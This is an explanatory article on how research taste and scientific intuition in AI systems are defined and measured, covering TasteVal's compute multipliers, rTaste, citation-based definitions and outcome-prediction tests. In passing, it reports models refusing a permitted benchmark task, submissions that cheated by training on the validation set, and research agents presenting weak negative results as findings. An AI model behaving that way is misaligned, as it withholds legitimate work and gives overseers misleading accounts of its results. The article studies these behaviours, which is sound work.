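# Measuring research taste and scientific intuition in AI systems

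## What research taste is and what a test of it must separate

Research taste is the judgement that researchers use to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results. Scientists have long used the word informally, mostly to describe other scientists. Researchers began trying to measure it in AI systems once language models could write research code, run experiments and draft papers with little help, because a model can do all of this and still run experiments that aren't worth running. Several groups published tests of taste for AI systems in 2026, but they disagree about what counts as a right answer. Some measure the computing time that a good choice of experiments saves, while others count citations or ask experts which proposal they prefer. Two published scores for "taste" can therefore measure quite different abilities.

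### Three experiments, twenty candidates

Suppose a researcher has trained a small language model to answer questions about documents, and its accuracy falls when the documents get long. She has one graphics processor (GPU) for a week, enough for three training runs. She has twenty changes to try, such as adding longer documents to the training data, changing how the model encodes the position of each word, or lowering the learning rate. If she tests one change per run, she will see the results of only one of the 1,140 possible sets of three.

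Her most consequential choice came before the notebook, when she decided to spend the week on long documents rather than, say, on the model's invented sources. That was *problem selection*, deciding which questions are worth working on. Choosing the three runs and their order is *experiment design*. If the first run can show whether the problem is in the data or the architecture, it will shorten the list for the second, whereas three unrelated tweaks may leave her knowing little more on Friday than she did on Monday. Then accuracy goes up by two points, and she has to *interpret* the result. If repeating the same run with a new random seed moves accuracy by three points, she has learned very little. Throughout the week, somebody also has to write the training code, fix it when it crashes and keep the GPU busy, which is *implementation*.

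Implementation skill is separate from research taste, but both affect the final number, so a test that reports only that number can't distinguish them. If accuracy is no better on Friday, the cause could be a bug, a poor choice of runs, a misread result or a question that nobody could have answered in a week. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah illustrates the distinction with chemistry in an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*. He says that handling vials and pipettes takes technique, while knowing which reaction to study is another skill.

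One remedy is to have a fixed model carry out the experiments for everyone being tested. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits the work between two agents. The model under test describes experiments in words and reads reports on them, while a second model, the same one in every run, writes all the code. Human experts taking the test also work through that second model. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) is closer to the researcher with the notebook. Six models each read a recent paper on language processing, propose five cheap experiments and rank them from most to least worth pursuing. One of two fixed executor models then attempts every experiment.

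When the same executors run every model's proposals, differences in experimental design become visible. Three language models, two of them also among the six under test, audited the experiments for validity and faithfulness to their stated plan. Proposals from the smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, passed as often as those from the larger GPT-6.1 Sol. But when the same three models reviewed the experiments that passed, they found informative evidence, whether for the hypothesis, against it or mixed, in 38% of Luna's and 74% of Sol's. Sol was one of the reviewers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Sol was also one of the two executors, but both executors served all six models, so coding skill is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

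Running all five proposals also provides results that an ordinary laboratory record lacks. A researcher who can run only three experiments never learns what the other seventeen ideas in her notebook would have shown. If one of the three succeeds, nobody can tell whether she chose well or whether half of her ideas would have worked.

### Four definitions and one researcher

*Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021), a rough note for people learning to do research, defines taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. On that definition, the researcher exercised her taste before she opened the notebook, and the three runs require something else. In the interview, Olah also counts choosing a good approach. Machine-learning researchers also use the word more broadly, for every open-ended decision with no obvious way to find the right answer: which anomaly to chase, when to drop a line of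 work, which experiment will convince a sceptical reader. People who use the word this way sometimes call the ability to choose problems strategic taste and the ability to choose approaches tactical taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn, citing Huang (2026), define research taste as picking problems to solve, choosing which experiments to run, and drawing conclusions from the results. TasteVal gives the model a problem and tests only *experimental taste*, which is how well the model chooses experiments and learns from them.

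The fourth definition looks to the future of an idea. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, mean by scientific taste the ability to judge and to propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they express impact in citations. If $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations that a paper $p$ receives in year $t$ after publication, its impact is the expected total over all years:

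$$I(p) = \mathbb{E}[c_1(p)] + \mathbb{E}[c_2(p)] + \mathbb{E}[c_3(p)] + \cdots$$

A model's capability as a judge is then its accuracy at picking the paper with the larger $I$ from two papers of the same field and period. Its capability at ideation is the average $I$ of the ideas it proposes when shown a seed paper. Strong taste requires both. Because $I$ is an infinite sum that can't be observed in full, Tong and colleagues use citation counts to date in practice. They defend this choice with Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as that verdict in science. The analogy is loose because Hume's judges had to be qualified, while anyone who writes a paper can cite. People also cite papers for many reasons besides admiration, such as using a dataset, working on a fashionable topic, or trying to refute a result.

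Now suppose the researcher uses her week very well. Her first run measures how much accuracy varies by chance, her second rules out the training data, and her third finds the fault in the position encoding and repairs it. But only one small archive uses the model, and the repair does not carry over to other models. She has excellent experimental taste, and TasteVal's method would give her a high score because it does not take into account who wanted the problem solved. She did badly by Olah's definition, because she spent the week on a minor question, and worse by the citation formula, because almost nobody will cite the repair. In the wider usage, she has poor strategic taste and very good tactical taste.

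A colleague with the opposite strengths picks a question that many groups will soon need answered, runs three muddled experiments and misreads one of them, but still publishes first and is widely cited. The colleague would do poorly on a test of experimental taste and very well on a test of expected citations. Whether Olah's definition favours the colleague depends on whether a popular problem is also a good one. An employer who wanted someone to run a GPU cluster on a settled agenda should prefer the first researcher, while one who wanted a new agenda might reasonably choose the colleague.

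### Intuition and insight

Two other abilities are closely related to taste, and tests often measure taste through them. *Scientific intuition* is the ability to predict what an experiment or idea will yield. If the researcher can correctly predict the accuracy of each of her twenty candidates, she doesn't need to run most of them. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly point out that a model that forecasts accurately can save its compute for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain.

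Intuition supplies a researcher's forecasts, but she can forecast well and still choose experiments badly. She could predict all twenty results perfectly, then run the three she was surest of and learn nothing. Kanke describes a useful small experiment as one whose outcome is not obvious in advance but for which the researcher's expectation is still accurate enough to act on.

*Conceptual insight* is a new idea or way of seeing a problem, as opposed to a search through known methods. In the example, it would be a twenty-first candidate, which the researcher proposes after noticing that accuracy falls with the number of people named in a document and hardly depends on its length. All twenty entries on the list therefore address the wrong variable. A test that only involves ranking the supplied list cannot detect this insight. An open-ended test can, but somebody must judge whether the idea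 is new and whether it is any good, which is much harder to automate than reading off an accuracy score.

Tests of taste are easiest in a *verifiable domain*, a field in which a checker can confirm a result quickly and reliably. Examples include formal mathematics, where a computer program can check each step of a proof, and training a small model to a target score. A laboratory's choice of research agenda is much harder to verify, because the results may take years and nobody sees how the rejected agenda would have turned out. Most tests of taste draw on verifiable domains, and the further a decision is from those domains, the less evidence there is for testing it.

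### Why anyone wants the number

AI systems already do much of the implementation inside the companies that build them. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which looked at agents inside four frontier laboratories and found no sign that any laboratory let the agents decide its research agenda or budget. Choosing what to work on was thus the step that people had not handed over, and how soon they can do so affects how fast AI research might speed up.

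When agents write code cheaply, GPU time for experiments becomes the scarce resource, and researchers who choose better experiments get more out of it. TasteVal defines experimental taste in these terms, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the serial computing time has twice the expert's taste. Forecasters can put this figure directly into models of AI progress, several of which depend heavily on how quickly taste improves.

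Measuring research taste matters for safety research because some laboratories hope to give models a large share of the work of making later models safe, and much of that work cannot be scored automatically. An agent that implements experiments well but has weak taste would produce valid experiments on unimportant questions faster than any human team could read them. Conversely, a model that reliably predicted the judgement of experienced safety researchers could replace some of their feedback. Telling these two kinds of model apart requires measuring research judgement directly, because a high score on a coding benchmark is little help.

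### When a score means what its name says

Every benchmark has a *yardstick*, which is whatever it treats as the right answer, such as an outcome, an expert's preference, a citation count or a later paper. Usually the yardstick is a *proxy*, a quantity that people measure because they cannot measure the one they care about. Researchers also use proxies to train their own taste. Olah observes that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of real feedback a year. He suggests asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10 instead, which gives noisier but far more plentiful feedback. Olah also reports an objection from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that most of his errors in research came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms. Olah saw much truth in that, and warned of survivorship bias.

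A small difference in the criterion for success can change how the same evidence is scored. In Kanke's study, each proposal had to state in advance a threshold that its result would pass. Four sets of proposals, from different models or teams, included an experiment on whether a model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. All the reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis that they do. Three of the proposals had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Scoring the agents by thresholds passed would have penalized the one that set the stricter test.

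*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its name says. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of how often AI benchmark papers address it. For the survey, 29 specialists read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five of all the benchmarks had a definition that specialists widely accept. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the test measured what it claimed to, 32.4% compared the models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These percentages are a little less precise than their decimals suggest, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was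 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The review predates the 2026 tests of taste, but it found benchmarks weak at measuring abilities like taste, which have several parts and no settled definition. Bean and colleagues recommend stating what the test leaves out, measuring each part separately, and controlling for unrelated skills that affect the score. TasteVal's fixed coder is one such control, and Jaffe and Sherburn say that their benchmark does not cover picking problems worth solving. *SoundnessBench* (2026) is narrower still. It tests whether a model can recognise a methodologically sound machine-learning proposal before anyone runs it, and sets novelty and eventual impact aside. These limits make it clearer what a high score on either benchmark would mean.

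A *retrospective* test uses outcomes already on record, while a *prospective* test records the model's answer before anyone knows the outcome. Retrospective tests are easy to build and can be very large. Tong and colleagues, for example, built 720,341 pairs of papers from existing citation data. The weakness of retrospective tests is *contamination*, the presence of test answers, or of work that reveals them, in a model's training data. Work that reveals the answers causes most of the trouble, because a model trained on fifty later papers that build on an idea can identify the idea as successful from memory rather than foresight, even if the test was not in its training data.

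Test builders have several defences. *Proof of Time* (2026) asks models to predict the citations and awards of papers that appeared after a cut-off date, which works until newer models train on later data. Kanke chose papers first made public between 3 August and 24 September 2026 and ran the agents in early October, before much follow-up work could exist. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and have not released them, which protects the test but prevents outsiders from inspecting it. A prospective test avoids the problem because the experiment has not yet been run, but test builders must wait for the result.

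That wait explains much about which yardsticks people use. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a review of automated research, argues that evaluations of new ideas rely on weak proxies (distance from earlier papers, or the opinion of a language model or an expert) and look only at the short term, although the value of research lies in how it redirects later work. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that showing an evaluator judges one property well does not show that it judges others well. A judge model, meaning a language model used to score or compare ideas, may agree with people about whether a proposal is clear and still be useless for judging whether it is worth a year's work. The table compares the main yardsticks.

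| Yardstick | Part of taste it can reach | How soon it gives an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute saved in reaching an expert's score | Experimental taste, on a problem that somebody else chose | Days; a TasteVal run lasts at most 120 hours |
| Results predicted before the experiment | Scientific intuition | At once for experiments on record; otherwise when the experiment ends |
| Agreement with experts | Problem selection and experiment design, up to the limit of the experts' own taste | Hours to weeks, while the experts read and rate |
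| A judge model's score | Any part on paper; in practice, the properties on which people have checked the judge | Minutes |
| Later papers, citations and awards | Problem selection, as the research community received it | Months to years; at once in a retrospective test |
| Novelty check against the literature | One condition of conceptual insight: that nobody has published the idea | Minutes to hours |
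| Checked proof | Whether a mathematical idea works; conceptual insight only after somebody studies how the proof goes | Usually seconds to hours, once a formal proof exists |

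## Scoring the choice of experiments by the compute they save

In *TastyBench*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Parv Mahajan and colleagues argued that research taste multiplies the value of compute. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, measures that effect by comparing the GPU hours that a model and human experts need to reach the same result.

TasteVal has eight tasks, including choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep all eight private, but they published the full instructions for a ninth task that they left out of the benchmark. It shows how the others work.

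### A data-selection task

The researcher receives about 5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of raw web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The pool has about 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. Nobody has cleaned it, so it contains cookie notices, navigation menus, spam and machine-translated pages as well as news articles and blog posts. The researcher can adjust a few training settings, such as the learning rate, but can't alter the model or the training script. The score is the trained model's *loss* on unseen text, averaged over the nine languages. Loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token, so a lower score is better.

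Every language counts equally, so Zulu matters as much as Chinese even though it has less than a hundredth as much text. The unseen text is cleaner than the pool because it comes from a filtered collection of web pages. The researcher may repeat documents, delete parts of them and use any public model to rank them, but may not translate or generate text. For example, she could repeat the Zulu documents ten times or filter the German ones harshly. She could also save the cleanest pages for the end of training, since the script reads documents in the order she gives.

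Jaffe and Sherburn required every TasteVal task to meet six criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | In the data-selection task |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontaminated | No solution is online, and copying the solution to a similar problem does not score highly | The pool and the mix of languages are specific to the task |
| Saturation-resistant | The best achievable score lies far beyond expert performance | Loss can fall until only the unpredictability of the text itself remains |
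| Realistic | The task resembles work in frontier AI research | AI developers also have to choose training data |
| Continuous | The score lies on a scale, with no pass mark | Loss can take any value |
| Non-trivial expert scores | An expert can far exceed a naive attempt within 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU | The model has only 33.5 million parameters, so it trains quickly |
| Diverse | The tasks together cover many research topics | Applies to the set of eight |

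The compute comparison depends on the continuous scale because it requires finding when one run's score matched another's. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and implementing each task to meet all six criteria. They reviewed the written specification, then looked through trial runs by AI agents, then had a person try to cheat on the task before solving it honestly. They revised or dropped any task that failed a review.

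### Taking coding out of the score

Earlier benchmarks gave the whole job to one agent, so their scores mix taste with coding skill. RE-Bench, which the evaluator METR released in 2024, has seven research-engineering problems on which agents and human experts compete under time limits. MLE-bench, which Jaffe and Sherburn helped to write, has agents enter 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. RE-Bench is also close to its ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 has a success rate of 0.97 on it, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which converts METR's run logs into passes and failures. The scales aren't comparable, but TasteVal evidently has more room left, since the same model needs two and a half times as much compute as the experts on it.

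Jaffe and Sherburn call the model under test the Researcher and the model that writes its code the Coder. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. The Researcher can read the task files, take notes and search the web, but its shell blocks any command that could run an experiment.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's example of the data-selection task, the Researcher first asks for a reference run with an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens per language, using whole documents in their original order and no filtering. Zulu and Basque don't have enough text to fill a share, so the Coder should repeat their documents until they do. All training settings stay at their defaults. The Researcher also asks for the loss in each language, the number of distinct documents and the number of repeats. The Coder writes the program, trains the model, scores it and returns a report. The Researcher reads the nine losses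 and decides what to try next.

Two more language models check this exchange. The *experiment monitor* reads each description before the Coder does. It rejects descriptions that contain code, specify file structure, would reveal test data, or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. "Improve the Zulu data" would presumably be rejected, since the Coder would have to decide how. On 30 descriptions from preliminary runs, the monitor's decisions all matched the authors' own. The *report monitor* checks the Coder's reports for leaked test scores and for research advice, because if the Coder suggested the next experiment, the Researcher could rely on the Coder's taste instead of its own. The Coder is not told whether it is working for a person or a model.

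The Researcher sees its validation score after every submission, but never its score on the separate test set, which decides the result. Someone who tries forty data selections and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss has partly selected for luck, and the hidden test set reduces the reward for that. An AI auditor also checks every finished run for cheating, and the authors review whatever it flags. Invalid submissions most often broke the rules by training on the validation set. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from the four newest models.

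Each run has 40 hours of H100 time, counted only while the GPU is busy, and 120 hours overall. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and may cancel it midway. Thinking doesn't use up the GPU budget, so a model can think at length between experiments. The rules require it to use the whole budget.

### The experts

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience related to the tasks. Participants had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. They had the same budgets as the models. Before starting, they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature, knowing only the outline of the problem. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

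At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the *expert baseline*. This baseline is demanding because the models' scores are averages over six runs per task. It is even more demanding in the compute comparison, where Jaffe and Sherburn use the fewest GPU hours any expert needed to reach each score. A model with a multiplier of 1 is therefore level with the best of a small group of specialists, and probably ahead of a typical one.

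The experts had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their proposals per run, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring model. Three quarters of the experts' rejections were for descriptions that left out too much. Their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, so the rejections probably lowered the experts' scores only slightly. A team building a similar test could still give its experts a practice task first.

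### Working out the two multipliers

Suppose that a naive submission to the data-selection task has a loss of 4.0 and the expert finishes at 3.5 after 40 GPU hours. A model reaches 3.5 after 20 hours and finishes at 3.4. (These losses are invented for illustration.)

The *compute multiplier* compares the two runs at the final score of the weaker one, which here is the expert's 3.5. The expert used the whole budget to get there and the model used half of it:

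$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{expert's GPU hours}}{\text{model's GPU hours}} = \frac{40}{20} = 2$$

If the model had finished at only 3.7, and the expert had passed 3.7 after 10 hours, the multiplier would be 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs, and then tasks, with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average to 1.

A multiplier of 2 means that the model needs half the time on the same hardware, but not necessarily that it could do the same work in the same time on half the hardware. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

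The *performance multiplier* ignores time and compares final scores, on a scale where the naive submission is 0 and the expert is 1:

$$\text{performance multiplier} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{naive}}{\text{expert} - \text{naive}} = \frac{3.4 - 4.0}{3.5 - 4.0} = \frac{-0.6}{-0.5} = 1.2$$

Here Jaffe and Sherburn take the ordinary mean over runs of the same task, counting a run below the naive baseline as 0, and then the geometric mean over tasks. If no run of a task beats the naive baseline, they score the task 0.01, because a single 0 would make the geometric mean 0.

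The compute multiplier doesn't reflect any progress the model makes after it passes the expert's final score. If the model had passed that score at the same point but finished at 3.2, its performance multiplier would rise to 1.6, while its compute multiplier would still be 2. The performance multiplier, however, depends on how bad the naive submission is. With a naive loss of 5.0, the model that finished at 3.4 would score 1.07 instead of 1.2, even though its result and the expert's were unchanged. Anyone who reports a performance multiplier should therefore say how they made the naive baseline.

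### Placing GPT-4 on the same scale

The compute multiplier also doesn't distinguish between weak models. Suppose the expert's first submission came after one GPU hour and had a loss of 3.8. Models that finished at 3.9 and 4.5 would both get 1/40, because the expert has no earlier result to compare them with.

Jaffe and Sherburn solve this by comparing each model with a reference closer to its own level. The three references are GPT-4 (OpenAI's model from 2023), the human experts, and Claude Opus 5.0. A model's release date determines which reference it is compared with, and for this purpose they assign the experts the release date of Opus 4.8. To convert between neighbouring references, they use models that can be measured against both. If such a model has a multiplier of 2 against GPT-4 and 0.1 against the experts, the experts are 20 times as compute-efficient as GPT-4. An old model that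 scores 1.5 against GPT-4 then scores 1.5/20, or 0.075, against the experts.

The conversion assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score. The ratio varied up to ninefold between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it separately for each task. They also use the conversion at the top of the scale, where they compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and then convert the result to expert units. A figure of 2.3 times the experts for a new model therefore comes partly from the conversion, a step the performance multiplier doesn't use.

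### What the models scored

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table gives a selection, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) | 23.9 | 0.6 |
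| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) | 23.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) | 37.2 | 0.2 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) | 84.8 | 0.0 |

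Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose entire interval lies above the experts. Its compute multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from barely above theirs to more than four times theirs. The intervals are this wide mostly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another. More runs of the same tasks would not narrow the intervals much. Because the errors are highly correlated across models, though, Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single score. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused to attempt one of the eight tasks. Scoring every model on the other seven barely changes these two models' multipliers, which become 2.25 and 1.68 respectively.

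The two columns of multipliers give quite different impressions of Opus 5.5's lead. In the data-selection example, a performance multiplier of 1.14 would mean a final loss of 3.43 against the expert's 3.50. Progress is slow late in a run, so a slightly better score can take many GPU hours to reach. A laboratory short of compute would care about the compute multiplier of 2.30, while someone who only wanted the best model after 40 hours would see a modest improvement.

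Opus 5.5 is also far cheaper than an expert. Its average run cost 282 dollars, including GPU time and the fees for every model involved, against 9,123 dollars for an expert, most of it salary. Jaffe and Sherburn expect that agents would score higher if they could spend as much as the experts do. Their results for Opus 5.0 partly support this, since it scored 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. They also built a version that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. On six tasks, this version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as ordinary Opus 5.0 at maximum effort (95% CI 0.86 to 2.18) and cost 53% more. It often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and listed the results that would make it abandon the run. A published taste score therefore describes a model at a particular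 effort setting, and scores can differ more between two settings of the same model than between two successive models.

The models at the bottom of the table struggled to take part in the benchmark at all, so their low scores are hard to read as a measurement of taste. The monitor rejected more than half of the roughly 400 proposals that GPT-3.5 made in an average run. GPT-4 chose an official submission in only 4% of its runs. In the rest, the submission with the best validation score counted under the scoring rules.

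### Where the experts were still better

Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts they reviewed, the experts with the strongest results used their first experiment to measure the random variation between identical training runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. The training script in the data-selection task fixes the seed, but a researcher could still shuffle the same documents and measure how much the loss changes.

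Fable 5.1 also packed several training runs into one experiment, while the experts typically made one change at a time. It rarely cancelled these bundles unless the code had a bug. The experts cancelled about one experiment in nine, while Fable 5.1 cancelled one in 39. The experts also asked about the Coder's progress more often, using another model that could read the Coder's work and answer factual questions. Every expert asked it questions, with a median of 28 per run, while 31% of model runs included none.

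Yet Fable 5.1 has a compute multiplier of 1.72. Either its choices of experiment were good enough to outweigh these habits, or the habits do little harm on these tasks. The tasks were meant to have low-noise scores, and a researcher loses less by skipping repeat runs when noise is low. A noisier task would test interpretation harder, but it would need many more runs to get a stable score. A benchmark could also measure this part of taste directly by reporting the share of accepted improvements that hold up when rerun with a new seed.

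### Checking the split between Researcher and Coder

Splitting the work could hold a Researcher back, since it never sees the code and may miss clues that a person working in the code would notice. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent on all eight tasks. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 (95% CI 0.38 to 1.80), against 0.84 when it directed the Coder. The ratio of the split setup's multiplier to the single agent's is 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so the split makes no detectable difference, although a moderate one in either direction is possible. The single agent cost about half as much, ran roughly three times as many training runs and scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score.

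On that evidence, someone who only wants to rank strong models could skip the Coder and save money. But Opus 4.8 is also the model behind the Coder, so its coding ability was similar in both arms. The check therefore can't measure how much a weaker programmer's score would fall if it had to write its own code, which is the distortion the split is meant to remove. It also doesn't test whether Opus 4.8 follows some Researchers' instructions better than others'. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 may have an advantage because they, like the Coder, come from Anthropic. Repeating some runs with a Coder from another company would test this, much as Kanke used two executor models in rTaste.

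### Does it measure taste or metric optimisation?

The AI researchers Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Pfau have objected that TasteVal measures metric optimisation rather than taste. There is a good case for this, because a TasteVal Researcher knows from the start what counts as success and can find out within minutes how well any submission does. In most research, somebody has to decide what to measure and may learn much later that it was the wrong thing. In the data-selection task, the Researcher doesn't have to ask whether weighting nine languages equally is a sensible goal, or whether a lower loss makes the model more useful.

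Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this in their list of biases. They say that their tasks are deliberately easy to verify, that scoring typically takes under ten minutes, and that a single H100 is far below the scale of frontier work. The tasks don't involve coordinating with other agents or choosing a problem. The strongest submissions came from tuning settings and adapting known methods, and none of the submissions they examined, from models or experts, contained a newly invented component. They rate their tasks as messier than METR's software tasks, at 7.5 against about 3.7 on a 16-point scale, but they assigned their own score and say that the factors their tasks lack are among the most important.

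Still, optimising a metric with two dozen experiments requires judgement about which ones to run. An agent that chose blindly would use up its 40 hours and make little progress. Older models such as o1 came close to this, usually making one working submission and then sweeping through settings around it. o1 ended with a compute multiplier of 0.07. It had the same metric and the same Coder as Opus 5.5, so the difference between them must come largely from the experiments they chose and what they learned from the results.

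Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much the visible metric matters. They rewrote four tasks so that the Researcher had no validation set and knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. In a similar version of the data-selection task, the Researcher might have to choose good multilingual training data and guess whether Zulu counts as much as Chinese.

| Model, on the same four tasks | Metric visible | Metric withheld | Share remaining (95% CI) |
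|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

Withholding the metric roughly halved both multipliers. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a loss of four fifths or no loss. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts' results come from the ordinary tasks, where they could see the metric.

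If the estimates are about right, they count against the strong form of the objection, because a model that could only improve a visible score should have lost much more efficiency without the metric. The gap between the two models also didn't close. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as compute-efficient as Opus 4.5 with the metric and about 9.5 times without it. In almost every run, both models built their own evaluation set. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the test score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for an unknown measure is part of research judgement, and the stronger model was better at it. But both models then optimised their score on the substitute, and somebody else had still chosen the problem and decided that it had a score.

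Models appear to do considerably worse at research that has no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents ran on Opus 4.8, which is close to the expert baseline on TasteVal, and they completed all of the engineering. The unpublished papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

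TasteVal's rules prevent or hide some of these failures. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, whereas a TasteVal Researcher has to keep going until its GPU hours run out. They tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and carried on. In TasteVal, they would have seen from a bad validation score that the approach wasn't working. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same problems.

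Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. They also marked the papers down for unclear writing, which is not a failure of taste. However, METR's tests from November 2026 had a similar result. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

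Hadfield-Menell and Pfau are therefore right if "taste" means the whole of research taste. A multiplier of 2.30 is no evidence that Opus 5.5 could set a research agenda, or even recognise that a project needed a different question. Jaffe and Sherburn's narrower term, experimental taste, fits the evidence better, as long as it is limited to problems with a clear score. Finding out how far the result extends beyond such problems will require more tasks in the withheld-metric test and a group of experts who also work without the metric. Until experts have done so, nobody will know whether hiding the score hurts models more than it hurts people.

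## Testing intuition by asking for results before the experiment is run

Testing scientific intuition takes far fewer resources than testing experimental taste, because it can use experiments that somebody has already run. In the most common version, a model is given a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, then predicts which idea scored better. For example, the goal might be to make a language model ignore its safety training, and the ideas might be two ways to trick it. Each question takes a couple of calls to a model, and nobody has to judge the answer because it can be checked against the experiment's result.

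### Making pairs out of papers

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind from AI conference papers. A language model extracted the goal, the competing methods and the results from each paper, then summarised each method without its results. Papers tend to describe rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the model summarised each rival method from the paper that introduced it.

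Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, because experiments in different papers may also differ in their data or settings. The winner is the idea that did better on more benchmarks, so an idea that is slightly better on four out of five wins even if it is much worse on the fifth. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the original papers. The most common mistake was reading a metric the wrong way round, so that a high error counted as a success. Over four rounds of checking, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

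This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair contains at least one idea that appeared after 1 June 2024, which Wen and colleagues give as the end of GPT-4.1's training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on the training pairs and gave it a search tool that retrieves only papers from before that date. The resulting system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning.

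That 52% may reflect some knowledge. The model is given each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and an answer that changes with the order counts as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one that always picked the same idea from a pair, but was right only half the time, would score 50%. A model that changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs and was right on 65% of the others would score 52%, even though its consistent answers were better than chance. A published accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the share of answers that changed with the order.

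### What the experts managed

Wen and colleagues also gave 45 difficult pairs to 25 researchers in natural language processing, with five researchers assigned to each of five topics. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. Each group's majority vote was used as its answer, and these answers were right on 48.9% of the pairs, while the system was right on 64.4%.

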